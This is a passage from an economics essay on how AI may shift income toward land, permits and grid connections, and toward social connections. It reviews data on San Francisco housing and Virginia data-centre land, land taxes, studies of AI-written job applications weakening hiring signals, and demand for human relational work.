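|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 9.3 | 1.6% | × 3.1 | −3% |
| 1 | × 8.9 | 5% | × 8.9 | −11% |
| 0.5 | × 6.9 | 34% | × 48 | −52% |

The wage falls in every row because there is less land for each unit of work, human or mechanical. The loss is small when σ is 2 or 1 but severe when σ is 0.5. In that case, after a hundredfold increase, the wage would be 97% lower and land's share of income would be 84%.

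Korinek and Stiglitz therefore make their claim that land's share rises conditional on σ being below 1. They also expect that as land takes more of income, saving land will become more profitable than saving labour, and inventors will respond. The pace of land-saving invention would then eventually set the growth rate of the whole economy. If taller buildings, better crops and more efficient solar panels made each acre ten times as productive, the wage in the example would not fall.

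Today's economy is far from this limit. According to Trammell and Patel, natural resources earn a much smaller share of income than in the distant past, and that share shows few signs of recovering. They expect it to approach 100% only when people begin to fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Even *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, a commentary sympathetic to George, treats the land result as a long-run tendency that holds only under particular assumptions.

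### An ordinary house in an automated economy

Most landowners own only the small plot under their home. Real estate is about half of all wealth for the poorer half of Americans, so a large rise in land values could in principle offset some of their lost wages, but Trammell and Patel think it will not. They note that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The house buyer pays mostly for a building that slowly wears out and, in a city, for closeness to other people. A cheap house is not used to make computers, robots or energy. Very rich people may bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but they will not compete for the million or so family homes around Kansas City.

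This is a good argument about the building. But George mostly meant closeness to other people when he wrote about the value of city land, so the disagreement there is about future demand. Under full automation, people who live in an expensive city only to be near their jobs would have less reason to stay, and Trammell and Patel would be right about them. Other people want to be near friends, good schools or rich neighbours, and machines do not supply more of those. Before full automation, AI can also make a few places more valuable to work in, which would raise house prices there.

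Housing also complicates the statistics on capital. Rognlie left it out of his test of Piketty's theory because, as Trammell and Patel explain, houses shouldn't be expected to complement labour in production as machines do. A rise in capital's share can therefore come from more expensive housing. Such a rise would not show that machines had replaced workers, and much of the gain would go to homeowners and landlords instead of shareholders.

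### House prices near AI companies

San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is the obvious place to look for an effect. Redfin's *Bay Area Luxury Home Prices Have Jumped 13% Since Launch of ChatGPT* (2026) divides the area's postcodes into five price bands. From 2020 to 2022, prices rose about 20% in every band. In the two years after ChatGPT's launch, they rose 13.4% in the most expensive band and 6.3% in the next. In the more affordable neighbourhoods they fell 3.8%, according to ARY News' *AI gold rush upends San Francisco housing market* (2026).

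New York and Los Angeles had no comparable split, which suggests a local cause. Redfin thinks it was AI wealth but says its analysis does not establish causes. Seattle had no such split either, although Microsoft and Amazon are based in the area, so large AI employers are evidently not enough to produce one. San Francisco's AI companies were start-ups that paid many of their staff in shares, which may matter more. By the end of 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees had sold nearly $7 billion of shares.

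Prices then rose faster. In October 2026 the median San Francisco home sold for $1.9 million, 26.7% more than a year earlier, and the most expensive quarter of single-family houses cost 39% more, according to figures from the estate agency Compass reported in La Vie Zine's *Anthropic’s IPO is here. Is San Francisco’s housing market about to pop?* (2026). But new wealth in a city does not automatically raise the price of its land. Compass found that earlier stock market listings had mixed effects. San Francisco prices rose by 15.6% around Facebook's listing in 2012, when the market was already recovering, but the listings of Uber and Lyft in 2019 did not stop a decline.

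San Francisco rents also rose 22% in a year, although the metropolitan area added only about 10,000 to 15,000 jobs over the same period, according to Insurance Journal's *San Francisco Rents Spike 22% in a Year* (2026). Ted Egan, the city's chief economist, called this a mystery and suggested that a few people moving in, nobody moving out and no new homes could be enough to cause a spike. When supply is fixed, even a slight rise in demand pushes up prices. A different measure, the median asking rent, was up 6.3% in October, while rents nationally were almost flat, according to La Vie Zine's *AI wealth is already changing San Francisco's housing market* (2026).

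AI wealth is only part of the explanation. The boom followed a slump during the pandemic, and Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (2026) also mentions technology companies bringing workers back to the office. At the end of 2022, 27.6% of the city's office space was empty, up from 3.7% before the pandemic. City land plausibly loses value when people can work from elsewhere and regains it when they have to return, but interest rates and much else also changed in those years.

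City land could lose more value if AI eliminated office jobs than if those jobs moved to people's homes. Remote workers keep their salaries and may still choose to live in the city, but people who lose their jobs may have to leave. San Francisco's prices are a poor test of this because AI companies are expanding there. A city with many office workers and few AI employers would be a better test.

### Scarcity made by permits and power lines

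Land on which companies can build data centres has risen most in price. Loudoun County in Virginia has about 200 data centres in 30 square miles. County supervisor Mike Turner (2025) told local officials in *Data Center Growth and Energy Constraints* that land zoned for data centres costs $2 million to $3 million an acre, while other land costs $200,000 to $300,000.

One sale in neighbouring Prince William County shows how an owner can turn cheap land into expensive land by getting its permitted use changed. The homebuilder Stanley Martin spent $51 million on a 270-acre site where it planned 516 houses. It then persuaded the county to permit data centres instead, and won a two-year court battle with opponents. According to The Real Deal's *Amazon drops historic sum on Virginia data center site* (2025), Amazon paid $700 million for about 70% of the site. Assuming every acre cost Stanley Martin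 the same, it sold that part for nearly 20 times what it paid. *4 Major Data Center Deals Changing NoVA's Landscape* (Williams, 2026) reports that a few months later another owner sold 97 acres near Leesburg for $615 million, a record of about $6 million an acre.

Buyers of these sites pay for permission to build, a location near existing cables and data centres, and above all electricity. The land itself is not naturally 10 or 20 times as scarce as the fields around it. The property brokerage Kidder Mathews writes in *When Power Becomes the Property* that land with a signed electricity agreement can cost many times as much as similar land that only has a place in the queue for a grid connection.

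The value of a grid connection depends on its location. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models connecting the same new data centres to the Texas grid at six different places. At Childress, even half a gigawatt of new demand would leave 496 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet each year, about 11% of what a load that size would use running continuously. Unmet demand varied almost a thousandfold between locations. But when the model allowed new gas plants beside the data centres, every location could support 5 gigawatts of data-centre demand without new transmission lines.

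Nobody can add to the coast of California, but a county can zone more land, a utility can build more lines, and a developer can bring its own generator. As they do, the rents from a grid connection should shrink. This may take years. Power lines are slow to build, and *AI for AI* (2026) shows that investors in power plants have a reason to wait, since each new plant reduces the scarcity that made building it attractive.

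Part of the shortage may also be illusory. *Phantom Data Centers Didn't Break the Power Grid*, a commentary, reports that requests to connect data centres to one utility's grid in Houston rose from 1 to 25 gigawatts in a year. It says that many applicants have no customer or construction schedule and are holding a place in the queue that they hope to sell. Britain has begun to let network operators cancel stalled projects' connection agreements. In *Power policy*, the law firm Linklaters expects this to make such speculation much harder.

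Governments can also make land scarcer. In March 2025 Loudoun County began requiring case-by-case approval for data centres. This may protect residents from noise and new power lines, but it also tends to raise the value of sites that already have approval. San Francisco's housing shortage is also partly due to rules that limit how many homes builders can put on an acre.

This evidence gives mixed support to premise 4, the argument's claim about which complements stay scarce. Owners of well-placed land have gained a great deal from AI, but much of what they sold was a permit or a grid connection, and officials and utilities can supply more of both. Stanley Martin's profit was also partly a reward for legal and political work and for the risk of losing in court.

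### Workers who own and workers who rent

Two hypothetical nurses in San Francisco do the same job for the same pay, but one owns a flat worth $1 million and the other rents one for $3,000 a month. If the flat's price rises by 26.7%, the owner is $267,000 richer on paper. If the rent rises by 22%, the tenant pays $7,920 more a year. AI has helped to widen the financial gap between them without changing either nurse's skill or salary.

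If the owner wants to stay in the city, her gain is smaller than it looks, because other homes there have become more expensive too. She benefits most if she sells and moves somewhere cheaper, borrows against the flat or leaves it to her children. Prices fell in the cheapest parts of the Bay Area, so owners there have not gained.

Tenants lose in ways that average rents do not show. Michigan Public interviewed a health-care worker who wanted a two-bedroom flat but settled for one bedroom, after seeing other applicants bid up the rent on a flat by $1,000 before he had viewed it. Rent control protects tenants who stay, but a teacher who needs to move would have to pay the market price and so may be unable to leave. Eviction hearings reached a ten-year high in 2025, which a defence lawyer quoted by ARY News blames on both the AI boom and the end of pandemic protections for renters.

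Even people with well-paid technology jobs pay some of their earnings to landowners. Fortune (2026) describes a technology worker whose rent rose 9.9% and who renewed the lease because moving would have cost more. An AI company that raises salaries in a city with few empty homes also raises rents for its employees and for other tenants.

Data centres create a similar division between owners and renters. A developer offered the owners of about 150 homes in Ashburn, Virginia, $4.4 million an acre for 130 acres, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Data Center Developer Offers Ashburn Homeowners $4.4 Million Per Acre*. That would average about $3.8 million a home. A family renting one of those homes would have to move and have no claim to the money. Data centres also compete with housing for land. *Big Tech Is Buying Up America’s Land* reports that one company bought and demolished a 55-home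 subdivision near Chicago, and that the region around Loudoun County has a shortage of more than 75,000 homes.

### Taxing land

A tax on land cannot reduce the amount of land, whereas a tax on capital can discourage people from building more of it. If a government takes half the rent on the three sites before AI arrives, the owner of the best site pays $20 and keeps $20. She cannot pass the tax on to the farmer, who would rather use the poorest site for free than pay more than $40 for the best one. She also gains nothing by leaving the land idle. Farmers therefore grow as much grain as before, and the government has $30 to spend.

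Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that if machines eventually enrich landowners at workers' expense, a government can tax the extra rent and compensate the workers without reducing output, so that everybody can end up better off. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) similarly recommend heavy taxes on the rents of fixed factors, such as unimproved land and radio spectrum, during the years in which AI reduces the role of labour. They would avoid taxing the ordinary return that persuades people to invest.

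Trammell and Patel note that a tax on land cannot take more than the rent, because nobody would want to own an acre that cost more in tax than it could earn. If 5% of income goes to the owners of natural resources, a tax that took all of it would raise only that 5%. This would be useful, but too little to prevent extreme inequality if most income goes to the owners of machines.

Valuing the land is a harder problem. Buyers usually pay one price for a site and everything on it, such as a farm with its irrigation system. An assessor can estimate what a house and its land would sell for and subtract the cost of rebuilding the house, but a given percentage error in the estimated sale price causes a larger percentage error in the land value. If the estimated sale price is $2 million and the house would cost $800,000 to rebuild, the land is valued at $1.2 million. A 10% error in the estimated sale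 price changes that value by 17%.

Permits and power agreements are harder still to classify. If a tax took the whole gain from rezoning, owners would have no reason to spend years seeking permission, and the supply of usable sites would shrink even though the amount of land stayed the same. Korinek and Lockwood note more generally that a high return may be compensation for risk rather than rent. An electricity agreement is also a contract with the utility and, according to Kidder Mathews, generally does not pass automatically to the buyer when land is sold. Lawmakers would have to specify whether a land tax covers it.

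Loudoun County taxes data centres' buildings and equipment along with their land. Turner estimates the revenue at $895 million for the 2025 financial year, nearly as much as the county's projected operating budget of $940 million. The county's property tax rate is about a quarter lower than its neighbours'. But companies can put their next building and its computers in another county, so this tax can drive away investment, which a tax on land alone would not do.

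A new land tax would also fall on whoever owned the land when the tax began. Someone who bought a San Francisco house for $4.9 million in 2026 has already paid the seller for the expected future rents, and would then owe tax on them too. Introducing the tax gradually would soften the blow to these owners. Valuation errors are another reason not to set the rate too high. If the tax takes 90% of the rent and the assessor overestimates the rent by 20%, the owner owes 108% of what the land can earn and would be better off giving it away.

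## Hiring when AI writes the application, and the value of connections

According to the argument, social connections will gain value along with capital and land as skill becomes less valuable. These connections, which sociologists call social capital, are personal ties that bring people information, recommendations, clients or access. AI could make them more valuable even if employers needed skill as much as ever, because employers often judge skill from written applications, and anyone can now get AI to write a good one.

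A programmer can lose the reward for her skill because software does her work, or because employers can't tell her from a weaker programmer and so offer both the same pay. In the second case, employers still need her skill, which is as scarce and productive as before, and a better way of recognising it would restore her pay. Premise 1, that markets reward ability to the extent that it is scarce, therefore holds only where buyers can recognise the ability.

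### Why a costly application used to work

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how employers can learn about ability they can't observe. They look for what he called a signal, something that is easier for able applicants to do than for others. His main example was education, but the theory also applies to a carefully written application.

Suppose half the applicants for a project would do work worth $1,000 to an employer, and the other half would do work worth $600. Tailoring an application to the project takes $100 of a good worker's time and $500 of a poor worker's, because the poor worker struggles to understand the problem. Employers compete for workers and expect only good ones to tailor their applications, so they pay $1,000 to applicants who do and $600 to everyone else. The extra $400 is worth the time for a good worker but not for a poor one. Only good workers therefore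 tailor their applications, as employers expect, so employers have no reason to change what they pay.

Tailored applications can distinguish good workers from poor ones even if tailoring makes no one better at the job, as long as it costs good workers less than the extra pay and poor workers more. If AI reduces that cost to nothing for both, everyone sends a tailored application, and employers can pay no more than the workers' average value of $800 without losing money. The good worker's earnings after the cost of applying fall from $900 to $800, while the poor worker's pay rises from $600 to $800, even though the good worker is still worth $400 more to an employer.

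Losing a signal can also help workers. If 90% of applicants were good, the average would be $960, and even the good workers would be better off than when they had to spend $100 to stand out. Good workers are worse off without the signal when poor applicants are common.

Many employers screen applicants by their CVs and letters, which AI can now write. *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker* (Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 94% of Dutch companies used CVs for screening and 80% used letters.

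### What a good proposal was worth on Freelancer.com

The most detailed test of this theory comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers worldwide post short jobs and applicants send a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs received 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers.

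Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals on nine questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the job and understood its goal. Four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, and a proposal that the worker had copied almost word for word from an earlier one got no points for tailoring. On a sample of proposals, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

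Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by about $26, when the average asking price was $149. Employers were responding to how well the proposal was tailored to the job, since its general quality had no clear effect on whom they chose. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same improvement helped only as much as a price cut of about $15.

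Proposals' scores varied more than before, but employers could learn less from the differences. In the earlier period, workers who spent more time on a proposal usually got a higher score. Among workers who got the job, those who had spent more time were also more likely to finish it with a five-star review. The average application took only about a minute and a half. Then the website introduced an AI tool that could write a proposal with one click. Its proposals averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and the ones workers spent more time on scored lower. A high score no longer predicted a good review. The time a worker spent still did, but employers can't see that.

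This is what Spence's theory predicts, though the applicant pool also changed. The average job received 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and the share of applicants who had never won a job on the site rose from 71% to 84%.

### A simulated market without signals

A weaker link between proposals and hiring doesn't show whether employers now hire less able people, so Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated hiring if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the model, employers would pay $97 more for a worker at the 80th percentile of ability than for one at the 20th. Without proposals, they have little information about ability, because reputation, country and the other things they can see explain only about 3% of the differences in it.

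| Outcome | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hires from the top fifth of ability | −19% |
| Hires from the bottom fifth of ability | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' surplus (pay minus the cost of working and applying) | −4% |
| Employers' surplus (value of the work minus pay) | Up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Able workers lose jobs partly because they tend to ask for more money. When employers can't tell who is more able, they put more weight on price. Able workers with high costs do worst, with 24% fewer hires. Employers as a group are no worse off, because the weaker workers they hire cost less. But an employer who could still recognise ability would have an advantage over the others, which gives employers a reason to look for a new signal of it.

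All the figures in the table come from a simulation, including the 19% fall in hiring of the ablest workers, which nobody has observed on Freelancer.com. Galdin and Silbert estimated the model only on data from before ChatGPT. The simulation removes the written signal completely, although a better proposal was still worth about $15 in 2024, and it gives employers no new way of judging applicants. It is best read as an estimate of how much the written signal had affected hiring.

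### Employers turn to past reviews

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what employers on the same website actually did, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. The website launched its AI writing tool in April, but only for workers on certain paid plans, so Cui, Dias and Ye could compare workers with and without it. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in an application matched those in the job description.

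Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written generic letters gained most. The link between tailoring and callbacks (when an employer contacts an applicant to talk) then fell by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks fell by 70% for letters that the tool had written, but it also fell by 36% for letters that workers wrote themselves. Employers who had recently hired on the site discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't, perhaps because they noticed the change in the letters they received.

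Employers put more weight on workers' reputation scores, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews. The link between reputation and callbacks became 22% stronger, but the link between reputation and job offers did not change significantly. Cui and colleagues found no change over the same months in the share of jobs filled, the share completed, or wages.

The stable wages and the 5% fall in the simulation describe different situations, so they need not conflict. The simulation removes the written signal entirely, whereas AI wrote only about 17% of applications after the launch, and the data cover just the first five months. Stable completion rates are weak evidence that the quality of the people hired didn't fall, but Cui and colleagues did not measure their ability directly.

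A good reputation is partly a reward for skill, since workers earn it by doing jobs well. It also resembles capital, because someone who built one before AI arrived can keep using it, while an equally able newcomer has none. Newcomers could once make up for this by writing a good proposal.

### Dutch students and their cover letters

Freelance coding jobs are short and past reviews are easy to find, but graduates looking for a first permanent job have much less of a record. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested how AI affected such applicants in the spring of 2024. Each of 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities wrote a letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Half could use ChatGPT 3.5, and the rest worked with AI websites blocked. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing that the experiment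 had two groups.

ChatGPT raised the letters' average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, and helped the weakest letters most, but it had no clear effect on the chance of an interview. Recruiters cared most about clarity and about why the student wanted the job. ChatGPT removed more than a third of the language errors but used longer words, so the letters were no clearer overall. It improved introductions and closing paragraphs more than the explanation of the student's motives, even though most students asked for help with that too. The experiment had too few students to rule out a modest effect on interviews. ChatGPT 3.5 was also far weaker than the models of 2026, which may be much better at explaining someone's motives convincingly.

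In a second experiment, 401 recruiters each read five of the letters. Recruiters asked to identify the AI-assisted letters were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers told recruiters which letters were AI-assisted, the recruiters became keener to interview students who had written good letters without help, but they did not rate the AI-assisted letters lower. The result for the best letters rests on only four of them, two of each kind, so it may partly reflect those particular students. If the result holds, able applicants would benefit from proving that they had written their own letters, but they currently have no easy way to do so.

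Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that AI-written letters could make matching graduates to companies up to 0.8% less efficient. This figure also comes from a model, in which the most able graduates are most valuable at the best companies but sometimes lose those jobs to weaker applicants.

### When AI hides ability and when it reveals it

In both sets of results, AI helps weak writers more than strong ones. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI could also make ability easier to see. In its model, the quality of an applicant's pitch is the sum of expertise, effort, luck and, if AI is available, a boost from AI that differs between people. Evaluators see only the total, and how much they can learn from it depends on whether experts or novices get the bigger boost.

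Let V be the variance of expertise (a measure of how much it differs between people), B the variance of the AI boost and N the variance of luck. C is the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive if experts gain more and negative if novices do. The share of the variation in expertise that evaluators can infer from the pitches is then

share = (V + C)² / (V × (V + B + 2C + N))

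and without AI it is V / (V + N). The table uses V = 1, N = 1 and B = 2.

| Who gains more from AI | C | Share of variation in expertise that evaluators can infer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 50% |
| Novices | −0.5 | 8% |
| Neither | 0 | 25% |
| Experts, somewhat | 0.62 | 50% |
| Experts, strongly | 1 | 67% |

AI makes screening worse even when experts and novices gain equally from it on average. Some people get more out of it for reasons unrelated to their expertise, so luck has a larger effect on how good an application looks. Experts have to gain considerably more than novices before AI helps evaluators.

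Cowgill and colleagues tested the model in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches and 801 who judged them. The writers were either job applicants with experience in data science or management consulting, or entrepreneurs who knew retail or education. Each wrote a pitch for the field they knew and another for the field they didn't, then revised both with ChatGPT. Experienced recruiters and investors, who knew which pitches had AI help, estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in the field.

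With ChatGPT, the evaluators' errors grew by 4% to 9%. They also became 6% to 9% more interested in paying for other evidence, such as a background check. But among writers from countries where English is not the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, and evaluators became more accurate. This is likely because experts knew the English terms of their field, so they could direct the AI and judge its answers even if their general English was poor.

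This exception probably doesn't extend to every international market. Many applicants on Freelancer.com also live outside the English-speaking countries, yet tailored proposals on the site still lost value. The exception might also shrink as AI gets better at supplying technical terms to people who don't know them. For now, AI seems to hide ability in most of the settings researchers have studied, but the measured losses are moderate.

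### What a connection provides

If employers trust application letters less, they may rely more on people they know. Whether this rewards something other than skill depends on what the connection is for.

A friend may simply pass on news of a vacancy. This news is useful whether or not employers can judge applications, so AI-written letters do not directly make it more valuable. *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) analysed experiments in which LinkedIn varied the new contacts it suggested to more than 20 million people. Moderately weak ties led to more job moves than close ones. A common explanation is that close friends tend to hear about the same vacancies.

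A recommendation from a former boss or colleague can still serve as a signal when a cover letter can't. Even if AI writes the recommendation, the reputation of the person who gives it suffers if it turns out to be wrong. In field experiments on an online job market, *Why the Referential Treatment?* (Pallais and Sands, 2016) found that referred workers performed better than other workers who looked the same on paper. Employers who favoured referred workers were therefore partly acting on real information about skill.

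In Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Judd Kessler describes another experiment, in which he and Sara Heller gave randomly chosen young people a short letter of recommendation from their summer job supervisor. Their employment was 4.5% higher over the next year, and their earnings were 4.9% higher over four years. They needed only a supervisor who had seen them work, not well-connected parents. The experiment shows that vouching for someone is valuable, but not whether AI has made it more valuable.

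Connections can also bring clients, as they do for the senior partner in the consulting example until an open online marketplace lets anyone find those clients. If AI-written proposals make it hard to choose a stranger on a marketplace like Freelancer.com, clients have a reason to go back to consultants they already know, and those relationships keep more of their value. Better tests of skill would help newcomers compete, but some clients would still stay with a partner they trusted.

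Finally, a manager may hire a nephew just because he is family. If the manager can see that another applicant is much better, the harm to the firm is obvious. Favouritism becomes easier to excuse when all the applications look equally good, because the nephew then seems no worse than anyone else.

Employers can partly control whether referrals bring them information or favouritism. Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, paid people in Kolkata to recruit someone they knew for a short job. When the payment depended on how well the recruit performed, people brought fewer relatives and more colleagues. A company that pays the referrer a bonus only if the new employee does well is likely to get more information and less favouritism.

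Friendships between rich and poor people may matter over a longer period. *Social Capital I* (Chetty and colleagues, 2022) used Facebook data to show that children from poor families earn more as adults if they grow up in places where poor people have more well-off friends. This is a correlation, and the friendships might work through schools or ambitions as well as job contacts. It suggests that connections are hard to acquire quickly, which is relevant to how fairly they are distributed.

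### Are more people finding work through connections?

Muhammad Hamid Zaman, a professor at Boston University, believes connections are becoming more valuable for finding work. In the opinion article *Technology and reinforcement of privilege* (2026), he mentions a computer science graduate who applied for more than 250 jobs without getting an interview, and writes that the graduates he knows who did find work found it through somebody they or their parents knew. This is one professor's experience, and a general shortage of entry-level jobs would also make applications fail more often.

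The best available figures come from Glassdoor, a website where people review employers. It analysed 1.2 million reviews of job interviews. According to StaffingHub, the share of job offers that came from online applications fell from 73% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, after a decade in which online applications grew steadily more important. The share that began with a message from a recruiter rose from 7% to 14%. Referrals accounted for 10% of offers in 2025.

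Most of this does not look like a return to personal connections. Recruiters' messages account for seven of the 13 percentage points that online applications lost, and a recruiter who searches online profiles and writes to a stranger is not using a personal connection. Referrals may have gained some of the other six points, but the published figures don't show how their share has changed. Referrals lead to 11% of interviews at technology companies, compared with 8% overall.

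HR Dive reports that interviews from referrals were 35% more likely to lead to an offer. The referrals may not have caused the offers, since employees may recommend people who would have done well anyway. The data come from people who chose to write Glassdoor reviews, who may not represent all job seekers. AI can explain only part of the pressure on employers, because the number of applications had been growing since 2017, well before ChatGPT.

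Surveys of employers can make referrals look more important than they are. In a survey of 529 American employers by the recruitment website iHire (2025), 71% said they regularly used referrals, but that could include employers who fill only one job in ten that way. Only 29% of job seekers in the survey had used AI to write or adapt an application, up from 17% a year earlier, so AI may not yet have had many of its effects on hiring.

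### What a recommendation saves an employer

A recommendation is worth paying for only if the employer can't learn the same thing more cheaply. Suppose one in 20 strangers who apply for a job could do it well, compared with one in two people whom employees recommend. If the employer can reliably check applicants one at a time, it will need 20 checks on average to find a suitable stranger, but only two to find a suitable person who was recommended.

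| How the employer checks | Cost per applicant | Cost of finding a stranger | Cost of finding a recommended person | Saving from recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads an informative letter | $5 | $100 | $10 | $90 |
| Sets a supervised test | $50 | $1,000 | $100 | $900 |
| Pays for a week's trial | $1,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 |

When application letters stop being informative, recommendations become more valuable, but how much more depends on the employer's next best way to judge applicants. If a cheap test works nearly as well as the letter did, connections gain little value. If employers can judge applicants only through a long trial, people without connections may never get a chance to show what they can do. Connections used for vouching differ from land because employers can invent substitutes for them.

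Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could hire people for short periods and learn about them on the job. This is easy on Freelancer.com, where most jobs are small. It is harder for a permanent post, because an applicant may have to leave a secure job for the trial. People with savings can take that risk more easily.

Columbia Business School's *AI’s Wrench in the Job Application Process* (2025) recommends live assessments and exercises based on the work. Supervision matters because in the Dutch experiment, 18% of the students who were not allowed to use ChatGPT tried to open it anyway, and only the block on the website stopped them. Testing applicants in person costs more, particularly if they live far away, but applicants don't need contacts inside the company.

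AI can also reduce the cost of interviewing applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a study mentioned in BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market*, the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel had either human recruiters or AI voice agents interview 70,000 applicants. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by people, and 17% more of them were still in the job a month after starting. People still made the hiring decisions, using the interviews and a standard test. This is encouraging because it suggests that employers could afford to interview many more strangers. But applicants can also use AI to help answer questions in a remote interview, and the more of them do so, the less employers will learn from interviews.

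Kessler proposes signals that take up applicants' time even when AI writes the application, such as meeting an employee for coffee. An applicant can't spend that time on another application, so the meeting shows interest in the job. It is weaker evidence of ability, and it is easier to arrange for applicants who live nearby and already know somebody at the company. Limiting the number of applications has a similar effect without requiring contacts. Freelancer.com allowed workers on its free plan only six a month, so each application used up part of their allowance even if it took little effort to write.

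Verified records of past work, such as the reputation scores on Freelancer.com, reward skill more directly, but beginners don't have any. In Kessler and Heller's experiment, a summer job was enough to produce a useful record in the form of a letter. Schools and training programmes could also have students complete supervised work and let employers see the results.

Employers then have to decide whether applicants may use AI in a test, since they will use it at work. In Cruces and colleagues' experiment in Argentina, AI closed most of the gap between more and less educated adults, so an employer who set that task and allowed AI would learn little from it. A test without AI would show the difference, but the employer would have little reason to pay more for the stronger applicants if the job consisted of such tasks and everyone did them with AI. Better screening can restore the reward only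 for skills that still affect the work when everyone has AI.

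## Human work that may stay scarce

Premise 4 is that few human abilities will stay scarce once everyone has AI. The main opposing view is that people themselves will be the scarce complement to AI, because buyers of some services want a human however good the machines are.

### Why richer buyers may want more human service

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls work relational when buyers value it partly because a person does it. He includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art, and says these sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

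Imas's argument starts with farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the money they saved on manufactured goods and later on services. Imas expects AI to make every standard product cheap in the same way, and households to then spend more of their money on human attention, which they want more of as they get richer.

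Cheaper food changed spending by altering relative prices and by making people richer. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2015), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, separated these effects using household data from the United States and India and postwar figures for 39 countries. Higher incomes explained most of the movement between sectors, more than 75% by Imas's account. If the same holds for AI, relational work could grow even if machines made every product cheaper at the same rate.

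Rich households already spend a larger share of their money on human work. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Hubmer (2018), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, traced products back through their supply chains to measure how much of each price went to workers' pay. That share was six to eight percentage points higher for what households at the 90th percentile of income bought than for what those at the 10th bought.

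These figures show that rich people buy more labour, but not that they want people to do the work. College fees pay for payroll clerks as well as lecturers, and few students care whether a person runs the payroll. Hubmer's spending data also end in 2015, when machines could do little of this work.

Imas has tested the preference more directly. In one experiment, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, would be unable to get it. In another, where people bid for art prints, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist and 21% to that of an AI-generated one. Imas thinks the increase was smaller for AI prints because people see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce. These results are good evidence about art and luxury goods, but patients don't value a nurse for being unavailable to others,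 and most of the 50 million jobs are closer to nursing than to printmaking.

His example from ordinary business is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided that this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each café. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay, though only the notes are a form of human service.

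### How much relational work would have to grow

Imas says that workers' share of income may well fall but will remain substantial. How far it falls depends on how much people spend on relational work and how much of that money reaches workers. The economy's labour share is the average of its sectors' labour shares, weighted by sector size, as *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) sets out for private business and public services.

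Suppose relational services receive 30% of all spending and pay 80% of it to workers, while other businesses pay workers 52% of what they receive. The labour share is then about 60%. Now suppose AI cuts the share that other businesses pay workers to 10%.

| Spending on relational services | Part of it that workers receive | Labour share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 31% |
| 50% | 80% | 45% |
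| 71% | 80% | 60% |
| 71% | 60% | 46% |

Spending on relational services would have to more than double to keep the labour share at 60%. The last row shows the effect of automation inside those services. Imas would still count a doctor as a relational worker if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. That doctor's work adds little to the labour share if the machines' owners can charge a lot for the machines' part, but if competition makes that part almost free, the patient pays mainly for the doctor.

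Customers also need the money to pay. Imas limits his claim to rich countries, where he expects higher incomes to fund the change. He is more worried about poor countries that depend on selling commodities to rich ones. Governments buy much of the teaching and care, so demand for it depends on tax revenue as well as people's preferences. In the model of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, the labour share rises when spending moves to public services, because these use more labour. But the paper notes that governments may be able to set wages in occupations where they are the main employer, so demand for nurses could rise a lot without raising their pay much.

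### New things to buy

Trammell takes the argument seriously enough to begin Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) with a case in which it works. Slightly rearranged, a person's satisfaction in his model is

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. However many machine-made goods people have, they can get at most N units of satisfaction from them. Human services can never add more than 1. In the table L stays at 1 and machines multiply.

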